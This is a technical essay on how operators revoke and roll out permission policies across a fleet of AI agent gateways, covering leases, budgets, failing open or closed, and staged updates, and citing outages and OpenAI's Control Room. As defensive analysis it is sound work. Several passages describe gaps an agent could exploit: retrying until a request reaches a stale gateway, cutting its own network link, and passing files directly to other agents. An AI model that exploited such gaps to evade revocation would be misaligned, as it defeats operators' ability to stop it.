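The budget limits how many operations an agent can carry out after a revocation, however fast it works. If the agent has used k of its n operations when the revocation happens, it can carry out n − k more. It then has to request a new credential from the authority, which refuses.

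The simulated figures match the formulas exactly because the one simulated agent carries out 100 operations in every tick. The match confirms that the program implements the formulas, but adds little evidence about real fleets. The 120-fold gap between the lease and the budget also depends on the settings. At this speed, a budget of 50 operations lasts half a tick, so the agent renews it 120 times as often as it would renew the 60-tick lease. In general, for an agent that carries out v operations per tick, a lease allows v × TTL operations and needs 1/TTL renewals per tick, while a budget allows n operations and needs v/n renewals per tick. Multiplying the operations allowed by the renewals per tick gives v in both cases, so at a steady speed a budget is no more efficient than a lease.

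Budgets are useful when an agent's speed is unpredictable, but they did not perform best in either of Parakhin's other two scenarios. In a simulated bank with ten slower agents, push allowed 14.9 unauthorised operations on average, leases 29.9, budgets 32.3 and polling 35.3. In the other scenario, an agent suddenly sped up to 12 operations a tick, and a monitor then revoked its access. Polling allowed 10.8 unauthorised operations, the budget 16.0 and push 108. The lease allowed about 2,951 because it was set to last 3,000 ticks and the simulation ran for only 300, so it could not expire.

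Parakhin simulated one to ten agents and acknowledges that larger systems remain untested. The bound applies to each credential separately, so the total grows with the number of credentials. It limits how many operations a compromised agent can carry out, but not which ones, so fifty forbidden emails count the same whether they contain newsletters or copies of the customer database.

In the example fleet, a budget of 50 emails works badly on its own. Each instance sends one email every 200 seconds, so the budget lasts 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. If all 12,000 instances had just received new budgets when the operator forbade email, they could send 600,000 emails before running out, compared with 3,600 under 60-second leases. This fits Parakhin's advice to avoid time-limited credentials for agents that carry out more than about ten operations a second, because the fleet's instances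 make only one guarded call every two seconds.

A credential can have both limits. It then stops working as soon as it expires or its budget runs out. Before it expires, an instance that sends v emails a second can send at most v × TTL, and before the budget runs out it can send at most n. Both limits apply, so the number of forbidden emails per instance is at most

min(n, v × TTL)

| Instance | Emails a second | 60-second lease only | Budget of 50 only | Both limits |
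|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.005 | 0.3 on average | 50 | 0.3 on average |
| Runaway | 10 | 600 | 50 | 50 |

The lease protects against many slow instances, and the budget against a single fast one. With these settings, the budget matters only for instances that send more than 0.83 emails a second. The operator could set it much lower, since an ordinary instance rarely needs to send more than one or two emails a minute. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives an example banking policy in which permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and has a budget of one call, which amounts to asking for authorisation before each payment.

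The gateways also share each instance's budget. If each of the 24 counted emails separately, an instance with a budget of 50 could send 1,200.

The operator can avoid this by giving the budget to the gateway instead of the instance. A gateway passes 2.5 outbound emails a second, so a budget of 50 lasts 20 seconds. The whole fleet can send at most 1,200 forbidden emails, however fast its agents work. This needs 1.2 renewals a second, the same as the instance budgets. But a runaway instance can use up the budget for all 500 instances behind its gateway, and they all have to wait for a renewal.

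### The parts of the divergence window

The poll interval or lease length is only one of the delays that add up to the divergence window. The table breaks two possible windows for the fleet into their component delays.

| Part of the delay | 60-second window | 5-second window |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the change from the policy source to the regional stores | 2 s | 1 s |
| Waiting for a gateway's next poll | 30 s | 3 s |
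| Fetching and loading the new rules | 1 s | 1 s |
| Reusing approvals stored under the old rules | 27 s | 0 s |

In the slower design, nearly all the delay comes from the polling interval and the lifetime of stored approvals. A faster network would save at most three seconds. If the operator discards stored approvals when a new version arrives, their lifetime no longer adds to the delay. The operator can also shorten the polling interval, but polling every 3 seconds instead of every 30 raises the load from 0.8 requests a second to 8.

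Enforcement on the gateway's own machine is usually fast. *ProcRoute* (2026) describes a system that controls which programs on a computer may use a company's private network. Once a new revocation number reached the machine, the system denied all of the next 1,000 messages within about 27 microseconds. Connections already open could last longer, because a clean-up process closed them only once a second. A mail tool that holds a connection open between emails could cause a similar delay.

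The window ends when the last gateway enforces the new version, but some harm can happen later. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes a limit on how much extra authority an agent may hold over time, and notes that requests already in flight finish under the revoked credential and that tools may have cached tokens. An agent can therefore exceed the limit by whatever authority it holds while the revocation spreads. The paper leaves measuring that delay to a prototype. An operator would also have to measure it in its own fleet, because adding up configured intervals misses copies nobody knew about.

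### Counting the harm

The fleet sends 60 outbound emails a second. If every gateway is late by the full 60 seconds, 3,600 forbidden emails go out. The worst case is 300 with a 5-second window and 312 with the 5.2 seconds that He and Yu measured.

The 60-second worst case occurs when all the gateways refreshed just before the change, which can easily happen if they all refresh on the minute. Suppose instead that the operator spreads the refreshes evenly, so that a different gateway refreshes every 2.5 seconds, and that the 60-second refresh is the only delay. The average delay is then about 30 seconds, and the fleet sends about 1,800 forbidden emails, or between 1,725 and 1,875 depending on when the administrator makes the change. Spreading the refreshes therefore roughly halves the worst case without requiring more of them, and also spreads the load on the source.

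A single gateway that misses an update can do more damage than the whole fleet does in a normal window. At 2.5 emails a second, a gateway that stays on version 41 for an hour passes 9,000 emails, two and a half times the fleet's worst case at 60 seconds. With a 60-second lease, the same gateway would stop after 150. An operator that has to choose should usually make sure that no gateway stays behind for an hour before speeding up updates to every gateway.

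Averages can also hide the risk from an agent that keeps trying. When 23 of 24 gateways have the new policy, about 96% of attempts to send a forbidden email fail, which looks reassuring on a dashboard. But if an agent retries and each attempt goes to a gateway chosen at random, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts reaches the stale gateway is

1 − (23/24)^50 ≈ 88%

At one call every two seconds, 50 attempts take 100 seconds. The agent doesn't have to be malicious, because a model unusually persistent about finishing its tasks would do the same. A shorter window leaves less time for retries. If the stale gateway catches up after 60 seconds, the agent has about 30 attempts and a 72% chance. If it catches up after 5 seconds, the agent has at most three attempts and a 12% chance.

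These figures assume every attempt goes to a random gateway. If each instance always uses the same gateway, retrying doesn't help, but the 500 instances assigned to the stale gateway succeed every time. Retrying also stops working after the first refusal if each call carries the highest policy version the agent's software has seen.

### Setting the window from a tolerable amount of harm

Operators often start with whatever refresh interval the software offers and never calculate what it allows. It is better to start with the harm. If H is the number of forbidden actions the operator can tolerate after a change, and r is the number of such actions the fleet attempts each second, the longest acceptable window is

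W = H / r

Suppose the operator can tolerate 600 outbound emails being sent after it forbids them. At 60 a second, the window can be at most 10 seconds. If copying and loading take up to 2 seconds, 8 remain for the lease. With a one-second allowance for clock error, a gateway can use its copy for about 7 seconds, so the 24 gateways make about 3.4 renewals a second. The operator should use the busiest hour's rate for r, because a window based on the daily average would let too many emails through at busy times.

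The formula also assumes that agents keep working at their usual speed. A runaway instance that sends 10 emails a second could send 100 in the same window, and six such instances would use up the whole allowance. A budget of 5 emails per credential, with renewals only from the policy source, would limit each runaway instance to 5.

For some rules the tolerable number is less than one, because a single email containing the customer database would be a serious breach. The formula then gives a window of less than 17 milliseconds, but a round trip to the policy source takes about 150 milliseconds. No gateway can keep its copy that fresh, so it must check with the source before sending each email that such a rule covers.

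## What a gateway should do when it cannot reach the policy source

A gateway can't check the current policy while it is disconnected from the policy source. A lease only postpones the problem, because the gateway has no current policy once the lease lapses. Its 500 instances keep making 250 guarded calls a second during the outage, so the operator has to decide in advance how the gateway will answer them. A gateway that *fails closed* refuses actions when it can't confirm the current policy, and one that *fails open* allows them.

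### Two histories that look the same

Gilbert and Lynch's proof carries over to a gateway with little change. Suppose gateway B loses contact with the policy source at 12:00, and at 12:05 an agent asks to send an outbound email. The five minutes in between could have gone in either of these ways:

- The operator changed nothing, so version 41, which allows the email, is still current.
- The operator recorded version 42 at 12:01, and the network lost every message about it on the way to B.

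In both cases, B has the same copy of the policy, the same request from the agent, the same clock time and no contact with the source. It must therefore give the same answer in both. Allowing the request is wrong if version 42 exists, and refusing it is wrong if it doesn't. B could delay its answer until the connection returns, but the outage may last for hours.

B can use a timer to detect that it has lost contact, but it can't tell whether it has missed a prohibition. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because B would then sometimes be wrong whether or not it had missed one.

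So B must either refuse or risk a forbidden action. The only way to avoid both is to delay the prohibition until B acknowledges it or B's lease expires, but the emails go out in the meantime.

### Which decisions can continue during a partition

The usual reading of CAP suggests that a cut-off gateway has to give up either safety or service altogether. Complete CAP, which Hellerstein derives from the general version of CALM, is more selective. It starts from a table of the outputs that a system may produce for each input, and from a set E of answers that the participants actually give. It then asks for two properties during a partition:

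- **Availability for E.** Each participant can still give every answer in E that its state permits, without hearing from the other side.
- **Partition consistency.** Whatever the participants have answered, they can still reach a common state on any input that extends all of theirs.

The theorem is that a specification can have both properties if and only if the answers in E are always compatible. This means that for any finite set of these answers, and any later input that extends the inputs behind them, the table permits some output for that later input that extends every answer in the set.

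The condition is necessary because a partition can isolate every participant from the others. Availability lets each one answer while isolated, and consistency then requires a common state whose output extends all the answers. The condition is also sufficient, because if the answers are always compatible, each participant can answer without waiting, and no answer rules out the state that they will later share.

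Hellerstein recovers the original theorem with a store that holds one value. One participant acknowledges a write, and another, across the partition, answers a read with the old value. If the two operations overlap, the two responses are consistent, because the read could have come first. If the write finished before the read began, only the new value is correct, but the reader cannot learn that. Gateway B is in the reader's position. Its "allow" at 12:05 is inconsistent with a prohibition that the source finished recording at 12:01.

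If a whole region loses contact with the source, its eight gateways can still exchange messages, but the theorem also rules out voting as a remedy. Hellerstein proves that coordination within one side of a partition can't fix answers that fail the condition. The gateways should still compare copies, since one may have received version 42 just before the link broke, and the others can safely adopt a prohibition from a neighbour. But if all eight hold version 41, their agreement is no evidence that the source still holds version 41.

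Applied to the fleet, the condition separates the decisions that a cut-off gateway can safely go on making from those it can't.

| Decision during a partition | Available and consistent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a call under a prohibition that the gateway holds | Yes | No later message contradicts it while the prohibition stands |
| Refuse for now, and let the agent try again | Yes | A later "allow" adds to this answer |
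| Record that version 41 allows the email | Yes | It stays true whatever version 42 contains |
| Count an email against the gateway's own share of a fleet-wide limit | Yes | No other gateway can use that share |
| Allow an outbound email now | No | An unseen prohibition would contradict it |

A gateway can use its share of a limit while disconnected because that share has a single owner, just as a voter in Hellerstein's election example can cast a ballot while cut off from everyone else.

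An operator can use the same idea for prohibitions by deciding who owns them. If only the third region's store can forbid email there, the region's gateways can keep allowing email when the link to Virginia fails, as long as they can reach that store. But a central security team can't stop email in the region until the link is restored or somebody there acts for them. Two regions must still agree on any rule that spans both.

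### Weighing a refusal against a risk

Complete CAP identifies the answers that carry a risk, but the operator still has to decide whether to take it. Let q be the chance that a rule the gateway hasn't seen forbids the call, H the harm if the gateway allows a forbidden call, and C the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Allowing the call costs q × H on average. Refusing it costs about C (strictly (1 − q) × C, but q is usually tiny). The gateway should therefore refuse when

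q × H > C

The chance q grows with the time since the last contact. If the operator's records show that it forbids any given kind of action about once every 100 days, or 2,400 hours, then q is about 1 in 2,400 after an hour without contact. Suppose the gateway's last copy of the policy allows both calendar reads and outbound email. The comparison below uses invented but plausible costs.

| | Reading a calendar | Sending an outbound email |
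|---|---|---|
| Harm of a forbidden call (H) | $10 | $10,000 |
| Cost of a refusal (C) | $0.05 | $1 |
| q × H after one hour | $0.004 | $4.17 |
| Better answer after one hour | Allow | Refuse |
| Time until q × H reaches C | 12 hours | 14.4 minutes |

The decision depends only on the ratio of the harm, H, to the cost of refusing, C. After an hour, the gateway should refuse any action whose ratio is above 2,400. The ratio is 200 for the calendar and 10,000 for email, so the gateway should allow calendar actions and refuse email. H isn't known exactly, but both ratios are far enough from the threshold that a rough estimate is sufficient.

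The estimate of q is more doubtful because it assumes that losing contact and needing a prohibition are independent. An attack could easily cause both, and an agent with enough network access might break the connection itself. If a prohibition is 50 times as likely during an outage as on an ordinary day, the time limit for email falls from 14.4 minutes to about 17 seconds, and the limit for the calendar falls from 12 hours to about 14 minutes.

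If the policy source itself crashes, nobody can record a new version, so B's copy is probably still the latest and q is close to zero. But an administrator who discovers a leak during the outage cannot stop the emails, and q does not include this case. For an outage of the source, the operator should therefore count the prohibitions it would have issued as well as those it did.

### The price of refusing everything

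Failing closed for every action is easier to test than applying many rules, but it refuses more calls. The example fleet makes 6,000 guarded calls a second, or 518.4 million a day. If its gateways are out of contact with the policy source 0.1% of the time, they refuse about 518,000 calls a day when they fail closed for every action, and about 5,200 when they do so only for outbound email.

The 0.1% amounts to 86 seconds a day for each gateway, but outages are rarely spread so evenly. If one gateway loses contact for 35 minutes, the total is about the same, but 500 instances can make no guarded calls during that time.

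Failures in the check itself can be more disruptive. Google Cloud (2026) reported that on 27 February a configuration change disrupted the safety filtering service behind all its Gemini models. The service lost capacity, and customers received more errors than usual for 1 hour and 58 minutes. The errors came from overload, so they don't show that Google chose to fail closed, but the effect on customers would have been similar. If the example fleet refused every guarded call for that long, it would refuse about 42 million calls.

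For some actions, the operator can make refusals less disruptive. A gateway can hold an outbound email in a queue until it reaches the policy source again, so the message is delayed rather than lost. It must then check each held email against the policy it receives on reconnecting, because the old approval might be wrong. A calendar read is harder to postpone, since the agent usually needs the answer before it can continue.

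### OpenAI's Control Room

The clearest published example of failing closed is OpenAI's Control Room, which the company announced in November 2026. Its check is in the inference engine, the software that runs a model, so a refusal stops the model from taking any further step. A tool gateway is more selective and can block email while still allowing calendar access.

OpenAI built Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself goes down. According to 凤凰网, if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engines also reject all requests from the jobs it covers until it recovers.

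The cache behind the 35-second stopping delay probably softens this rule, because an engine that holds a recent authorisation can keep running through an interruption of a few seconds. That complicates OpenAI's plan to make stops immediate. If the company removed the cache, every brief loss of contact would interrupt research. It could instead push stop orders to the engines and keep the cached authorisations for outages, much as a fleet can combine push with leases.

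Failing closed is practical for Control Room partly because the system covers research workloads, including reinforcement learning, model evaluation, agent sampling and data processing. It already refuses jobs by default across all of OpenAI's frontier-model research, and the company is extending this to other research jobs. Public services run on a more centralised architecture with separate arrangements for taking models offline. Pausing a research job for an hour wastes computing time and delays staff, but no customer is waiting for the output. Research jobs could also do more harm than public services, because a model still in training has been tested less than one on sale. If engines kept running jobs while Control Room was down, OpenAI would lose its central means of stopping them when it might need it most.

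OpenAI had reason to want a quicker stop. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September staff acknowledged an alert within three minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

A long delay can occur before anyone decides to act, or between the decision and its effect. Control Room's 35 seconds and a fleet's divergence window both cover only the time after the decision. Suppose the example fleet's agents are leaking data by email, and the operator takes two and a half hours to forbid it. The agents send 540,000 emails in that time. If the prohibition then takes 35 seconds to reach every gateway, they send at most another 2,100, so faster gateways would help this operator very little.

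To decide faster, the operator has to authorise some stops in advance. OpenAI's monitoring models inspect the reasoning and actions of models in training and, depending on the risk, either raise an alert or pause the job directly. Some automatic pauses will be mistakes, but their cost is C and a person can lift them, so they are easier to accept than automatic actions with irreversible effects. Failing closed doesn't replace this monitoring, because a job keeps its authorisation if the monitors miss a problem while Control Room is working normally.

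### Google's plan to fail open

Google, by contrast, plans to make one of its own policy checks fail open. Its Service Control system checks that requests to Google's cloud interfaces are authorised and applies policies such as quotas, which limit how much each customer may use. In June 2025 a defect in how it handled a policy change crashed the system worldwide, and customers' requests failed with it. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report, in which the company commits to dividing Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can keep serving requests if one check breaks.

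For quotas, the formula supports Google's plan to fail open. A customer that exceeds its quota for an hour uses some capacity it hasn't paid for or that others need. Refusing every request stops businesses around the world, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one of the larger regions. But Google's stated plan doesn't distinguish quota checks from authorisation checks, and the formula could favour failing closed for a check that protects private data. For an AI fleet, isolating the checks from each other is the safer part of the plan to copy, because a broken quota check can then fail open while a check on outbound email fails closed.

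The outage also differed from a partition because Google's rules had reached every region within seconds, but the program applying them crashed. In a partition, gateway B's program works, but its copy of the rules may be old. If B fails open, it can still refuse whatever version 41 forbids. If B's program crashes and the operator lets calls bypass it, no rules apply, not even long-standing ones. The two faults need separate settings because continuing on the last copy may be reasonable for many actions, but letting calls through without any check rarely is.

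Even continuing on the last copy works only while nothing changes, as another Google incident showed a month later. According to the company's account, reproduced in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), someone disconnected the active switch serving a network's control system instead of the spare. This split the control system into parts that could not communicate. The network failed open, as designed, and kept running. Then an operational change altered the network's layout, its information became stale, and it began losing traffic. The disruption lasted until Google moved services elsewhere and restored the connection.

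A fleet operator can postpone routine policy changes while any gateway is out of contact. It can't postpone an urgent prohibition, so it needs a way to enforce one without relying on that gateway. For outbound email, it can raise the minimum policy version that the mail tool accepts, or block the network route from the gateway to the mail server.

Failing closed may lock the operator out. During the June outage, Google's public status system also went down, and the first incident report appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also lost the monitoring they ran on Google Cloud. If a fleet's repair agents or administrators send their calls through the gateways, a gateway that refuses everything will also refuse the calls needed to fix it. The repair route therefore has to bypass the gateways, with separate and very narrow access.

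Recovery also needs planning. When Google's Service Control servers restarted in the larger regions, they overloaded the database behind them, which slowed their recovery. Google's remedy is randomised exponential backoff, in which each server waits a random time before retrying and waits longer after each failure. Twenty-four gateways are unlikely to overwhelm a policy source, but 12,000 agents retrying refused calls at the same moment might overwhelm the gateways.

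### Different limits for different actions

OpenAI's and Google's choices can both be right because H and C differ so much between the two. H and C can differ just as much between two tools in one fleet, so the operator should attach a fallback to each kind of action and send it to the gateways with the policy. That way, B already has the instruction when the connection fails.

The fallback can include a grace period, during which a gateway goes on using its last copy. If the operator issues prohibitions on an action at a rate λ, then q is roughly λ multiplied by the time since the last contact, and q × H reaches C after

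grace period = C / (λ × H)

The table uses the more cautious estimate of λ, in which prohibitions are 50 times as likely during an outage, at one every 48 hours. Its figures for the bank's agents use assumed costs of $5,000 for refusing to freeze an account during a theft and $200 for correcting a wrongful freeze.

| Action allowed by the last copy | Grace period | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing an account with a fraud alert | 50 days | Refuse and call a person |
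| Reading a calendar | 14 minutes | Refuse, and let the agent retry |
| Sending an ordinary outbound email | 17 seconds | Hold until contact returns |
| Emailing customer records | None | Refuse |

In practice, the 50-day figure means that the gateway should keep freezing accounts throughout any realistic outage, since no operator should leave a gateway out of contact for 50 days.

A grace period of 17 seconds lets through at most 43 forbidden emails at one gateway, or about 350 if a whole region loses contact. In return, the shortest network faults don't interrupt email. The operator also has to compare each grace period with the lease. With a 60-second lease, the gateway stops sending email well before the lease expires. It keeps allowing calendar reads long afterwards, when the source may already have put a new version into force on the assumption that no gateway is still using the old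 one. Calendar reads then lose the lease's guarantee, so the operator should extend the grace period past the lease only for actions where that loss is acceptable.

Each gateway must time its grace period from the policy source's last confirmation, which is easy to get wrong in a fleet with regional stores. Suppose the link between Virginia and the third region's store fails. All eight gateways in that region can still reach the store, and it still answers their polls with version 41. If they count each answer as contact with the source, the grace period never ends. To prevent this, the source should put a signed timestamp on every confirmation, and the stores should pass it on unchanged. Each gateway can then measure the age of its policy from that timestamp.

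## Rolling out a change without breaking the fleet or mixing rules

When all 24 gateways can reach the policy source, the operator can activate a new policy version across the fleet within seconds. A faulty version can break the whole fleet just as quickly. In a staged rollout, the operator starts with one gateway and continues only if that gateway keeps working. This catches many faults early, but the remaining gateways apply the old rules until the last stage.

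Suppose the operator sends version 42 to one gateway, waits ten minutes, sends it to the rest of that gateway's region, waits another ten, and then sends it to the other two regions. The table compares this with sending it to every gateway within 10 seconds. The faulty version makes a gateway refuse every guarded call, and the staged figure assumes that the operator notices the fault while only the first gateway has that version.

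| Rollout | Forbidden emails sent if version 42 works | Calls refused per minute if it is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | Up to 600 | 360,000 |
| Staged | 58,500 | 15,000 |

The delay matters mainly for the email prohibition, since agents can retry refused calendar reads.

### How updates have broken whole fleets

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 followed a staged rollout. According to the incident report that Ventrata reproduces, Google began releasing new code for quota checks region by region on 29 May. No region failed, because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived. That change came two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, as a record with blank fields. Google Workspace (2025) traced the change to an automated quota update. The record reached every region within seconds, and the servers that read it crashed and restarted in a loop. Engineers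 identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished disabling the faulty code within 40. Google had staged the code but not the data that triggered the fault, and waiting longer between regions would not have exposed it.

A fleet operator can have the same problem with rules for rare actions. If the fleet attempts an action 24 times a day, any one gateway handles it about once a day, so a ten-minute stage probably won't trigger the rule. The operator has to send test calls through the first gateway.

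Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters web traffic, had two outages of this kind within three weeks. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how a change to database permissions altered a file that no one had edited. The file listed the features used by Cloudflare's bot-detection classifier, and a query regenerated it every five minutes. After the permissions change, the query returned duplicate rows, which pushed the list from about 60 features past the limit of 200 built into Cloudflare's traffic software, and the software failed.

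Cloudflare was updating the database cluster gradually, but it sent each new list to the whole network at once. Queries on updated parts of the cluster produced bad lists while the rest produced good ones, so the network kept failing and recovering, which led engineers to suspect an attack. The first errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic recovered only at 14:30, after Cloudflare had distributed an older copy of the list. A health check that counted only errors would have missed the problem for customers on an older version of the software. They saw no errors, but every visitor received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots turned away many real people.

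The second outage, on 5 December 2025, began while Cloudflare was gradually rolling out a larger memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability (Cloudflare, 2025). The buffer would let its firewall inspect more of each request. An internal testing tool didn't support the new size, so engineers made the seemingly harmless change of turning it off, through a separate system that reached every server within seconds. They used a kill switch that had worked several times before but had never been applied to this type of rule, and it triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. The outage affected about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC.

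OpenAI spread a change over 29 minutes on 11 December 2024, which was still too fast. The change, described in OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), added a telemetry service to collect measurements from the company's server clusters. The service made every server send resource-intensive requests to its cluster's control plane, the software that administers the cluster. In large clusters, these requests overwhelmed the control plane. A test the day before had found no problem because the fault appeared only above a certain cluster size. Servers also cached the addresses they used to find one another, and these cached copies expired over about 20 minutes.

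OpenAI applied the change to all its clusters between 2:51 and 3:20 p.m. Alerts fired at 3:13 and customers began to notice at 3:16, when the rollout was nearly finished. To remove the telemetry service, engineers needed the control plane that it had overwhelmed, so the last cluster did not recover until 7:38. Each stage therefore has to last longer than any cache that could hide a failure. If a tool in the example fleet cached approvals for 15 minutes, the ten-minute stages would be too short.

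Health checks can also pass because they finish before the fault appears. Microsoft reported that this happened in the 29 October 2025 outage of Azure Front Door, its content delivery network. The faulty configuration caused a failure only some time after a server had accepted it, so all the checks passed. In an earlier incident that month, Microsoft's protection system blocked a faulty configuration, but a manual override let it through.

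### What the operators changed

Apart from Microsoft, whose later changes are not covered here, all these companies decided to roll out changes more slowly. Google committed to copying data between regions incrementally, even where the business wants the data to be consistent worldwide almost immediately, and to putting changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default. OpenAI promised phased rollouts for all infrastructure configuration, tests that deliberately introduce bad changes, and emergency access to the control plane.

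Two weeks after its December outage, Cloudflare wrote in its recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025), that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". It then built Snapstone, a tool described in *Code Orange* (2026) that packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the network's health and automatically reverts the change if something goes wrong. For one of its main systems, Cloudflare also sends changes to free customers first and updates its most critical segments more slowly.

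Companies rarely write post-mortems about fast changes that work, such as the settings changes that Cloudflare's customers routinely make worldwide within seconds. The outages are therefore poor evidence of how often fast changes fail. They are more useful for estimating recovery time, which ranged from 25 minutes for Cloudflare in December to more than four hours for OpenAI.

Whether an urgent prohibition should skip the stages depends largely on how quickly the operator can undo a faulty version. In the example, staging lets through 57,900 more forbidden emails than an instant rollout. Skipping the stages causes 345,000 more refused calls for every minute that a faulty version stays in force. If one version in a hundred is faulty (a guess), the average across all versions is 3,450 more refused calls for each minute of recovery time, which reaches 57,900 at about 17 minutes. An operator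 that considers a forbidden email and a refused call equally bad should therefore skip the stages only if it can undo a faulty version within about 17 minutes. If it considers the email ten times as bad, the limit is nearly three hours.

Two of Cloudflare's remedies need changes before a fleet can use them for prohibitions. One is automatic rollback, which could undo a working prohibition. Monitors usually treat a rise in errors as a sign of a bad release, but under version 42 the first gateway should refuse about 2.5 emails a second, and more if agents retry. The monitor should instead check for crashes and refusals that version 42 doesn't call for.

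Cloudflare calls the other remedy "fail stale". A server that can't read a new configuration keeps the last one that worked, and fails open or closed only if that one is missing. Under this rule, a gateway that couldn't read version 42 would keep allowing outbound email, even with a working connection to the policy source. An unreadable new version is much stronger evidence of a missed prohibition than a brief network fault, so the gateway should hold outbound email and alert the operator.

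### Two safe versions and an unsafe mixture

A rollout can cause harm even when both versions of a policy are sound. Suppose version 1 of a policy on customer files lets agents export redacted files and send files to outside partners. Version 2 also lets them export unredacted files, for an internal audit, but forbids sending any file. Under either version alone, unredacted data can't leave the company.

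| Action | Version 1 | Version 2 | Gateway A on version 2, gateway B on version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export a redacted file | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Export an unredacted file | Refused | Allowed | Allowed at A |
| Send a file outside | Allowed | Refused | Allowed at B |

During the rollout, an agent can export an unredacted file through gateway A and send it to a partner through gateway B. Each gateway applies its own version of the policy correctly, but neither version allows the combined result.

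*Consistent Updates for Scalable Microservices* (Chait-Roth, Namjoshi and Wies, 2026) cites a study of 120 failed upgrades of distributed systems, in which interactions between incompatible versions caused most of the errors. It also describes the case of Knight Capital, a trading company ruined in 45 minutes in 2012 when new-version messages reached a server still running the old version and started an endless cycle of trades.

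### When an update counts as consistent

Chait-Roth and colleagues study services in which interchangeable servers, called workers, handle clients' requests and keep all lasting data in a shared database. In the fleet, the gateways correspond to the workers, the agents to the clients, and the files and calendars to the database.

In an *atomic* update, all workers switch versions at the same moment, while none is handling a request, as if the operator had shut down and restarted the service. An update is *consistent* if, for every client, some run with an atomic update would have produced the same responses to that client. The moment of the switch may differ from client to client. The file leak is inconsistent because the agent's unredacted export could happen only after the switch, but its later send could happen only before it.

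To prevent such sequences, Chait-Roth and colleagues start with a rule called orderedness. Once a client has received a response from an updated worker, all its later requests go to updated workers. In the example, an agent that has exported a file through A can no longer send it through B. But a second agent that has not yet used an updated gateway could find the file in a shared folder and send it through B.

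Their next algorithm catches this by checking whether requests *commute*, meaning that they could happen in either order with the same responses and the same final data. It works like this:

1. An update manager numbers every incoming request, and the database processes them in that order.
2. If a client has already seen the new version, its request goes to an updated worker.
3. For any other client, the manager checks whether the old version's handling of the request could move ahead of everything that updated workers have done so far without changing any result.
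4. If it could, any worker may handle the request. If not, an updated worker must.

The second agent's request to send the file couldn't have come before the export, because the file didn't exist yet, so the manager passes the request to gateway A, which refuses it. A request to read an unrelated calendar could have come before the export, so either gateway can handle it. When the update is finished, all the old-version actions could have happened before all the new-version ones, as in an atomic update.

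Two further algorithms rely on compatibility. Under *forward compatibility*, old workers receive only requests they can answer exactly as a new worker would. The manager may translate requests to make this possible. The service then appears to switch as soon as the first worker is updated. Under *backward compatibility*, new workers receive only requests they can answer as an old worker would, so the service appears to switch when the last worker is updated.

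For the email prohibition, forward compatibility is clearly better. Once one gateway has version 42, the operator can route all outbound email and calendar reads to it. The other 23 gateways handle only calls on which versions 41 and 42 agree, so the whole fleet behaves as if it were on version 42. But the operator must first configure whatever routes the calls to recognize those the two versions treat differently. If 12,000 instances each choose their own gateway, the operator has to update 12,000 routers instead of 24 gateways.

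### Why the rollout has to take account of what the rules mean

Many rollout tools handle a policy as an opaque file, which they send to 5% of servers, then 50%, then all of them. Chait-Roth and colleagues prove that no such method can guarantee consistency. More exactly, no update algorithm has all three of these properties:

- It lets old and new workers operate on the shared data at the same time, for at least one system.
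- It guarantees consistent updates for every system.
- It is *oblivious*, meaning that its decisions don't depend on the content of any message.

The proof starts with any oblivious algorithm that allows mixing, and a run in which mixing occurs. A service is then built to expose the mixing: old workers send the database a 0, and new workers send a 1. The database normally answers 0, but it answers 1 if a 0 arrives after a 1, which can happen only if an old worker acts after a new one. Because the algorithm ignores message content, it must allow the same sequence of events in this service. Some client therefore receives a 1, which never happens with an atomic update.

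The orderedness rule is oblivious, so it couldn't stop the second agent. An operator who wants to avoid analysing the rules has to prevent the versions from mixing at all. A *blue/green* update does this by building a complete second copy of the system and switching all traffic to it, which doubles the resources needed. A *big flip* does it by shutting down half the workers at a time, which halves capacity during the update.

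The commutativity algorithm requires someone to work out in advance which actions commute, and putting every database operation in order can cause serious delays. Chait-Roth and colleagues leave implementation to future work, so we don't yet know how much the algorithm would slow a real fleet. They also assume that clients don't communicate directly, which is false for agents that delegate tasks to one another. One agent could pass an unredacted file directly to another, and the update manager would have no record of it.

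A more basic limitation for safety rules is that a consistent update can still be slow. An ordinary outbound email commutes with almost everything other agents do, so the algorithm may keep sending emails through gateways on version 41 until the last gateway is updated. Each agent sees a clean switch, but emails that the new rules forbid still go out during the update. The operator therefore needs a time limit to stop single forbidden actions, as well as consistency to stop dangerous combinations.

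### Putting version 42 into force

Policies are small, so a gateway can hold two versions in memory and move from version 41 to version 42 through three settings. One of these, "Both", is the intermediate policy introduced earlier for mixed updates.

| Setting | What the gateway allows | Outbound email | Calendar reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded | What version 41 allows | Allowed | Refused |
| Both | Only what both versions allow | Refused | Refused |
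| Released | What version 42 allows | Refused | Allowed |

The operator takes the fleet through these settings in four steps:

1. Load version 42 without activating it, first on one gateway, then in one region, then everywhere. Compare its decisions with version 41's on live calls.
2. Switch all 24 gateways to "Both" at once.
3. Wait until every gateway has confirmed the switch. If one doesn't respond, block its route to the mail server and keep it from returning on version 41.
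4. Switch the gateways to "Released" in stages.

Even an inactive version needs staging, because Google's servers crashed just from reading the faulty record. The comparison in step 1 should run in a separate process, so that a crash there doesn't stop the gateway. Versions 41 and 42 should disagree only about calendar reads and outbound email, which make up 1% of guarded calls. If version 42 would refuse 40% of calls, one of its rules probably matches too many calls, and the operator can correct it before any agent is affected. The comparison works the same way for a retrained classifier.

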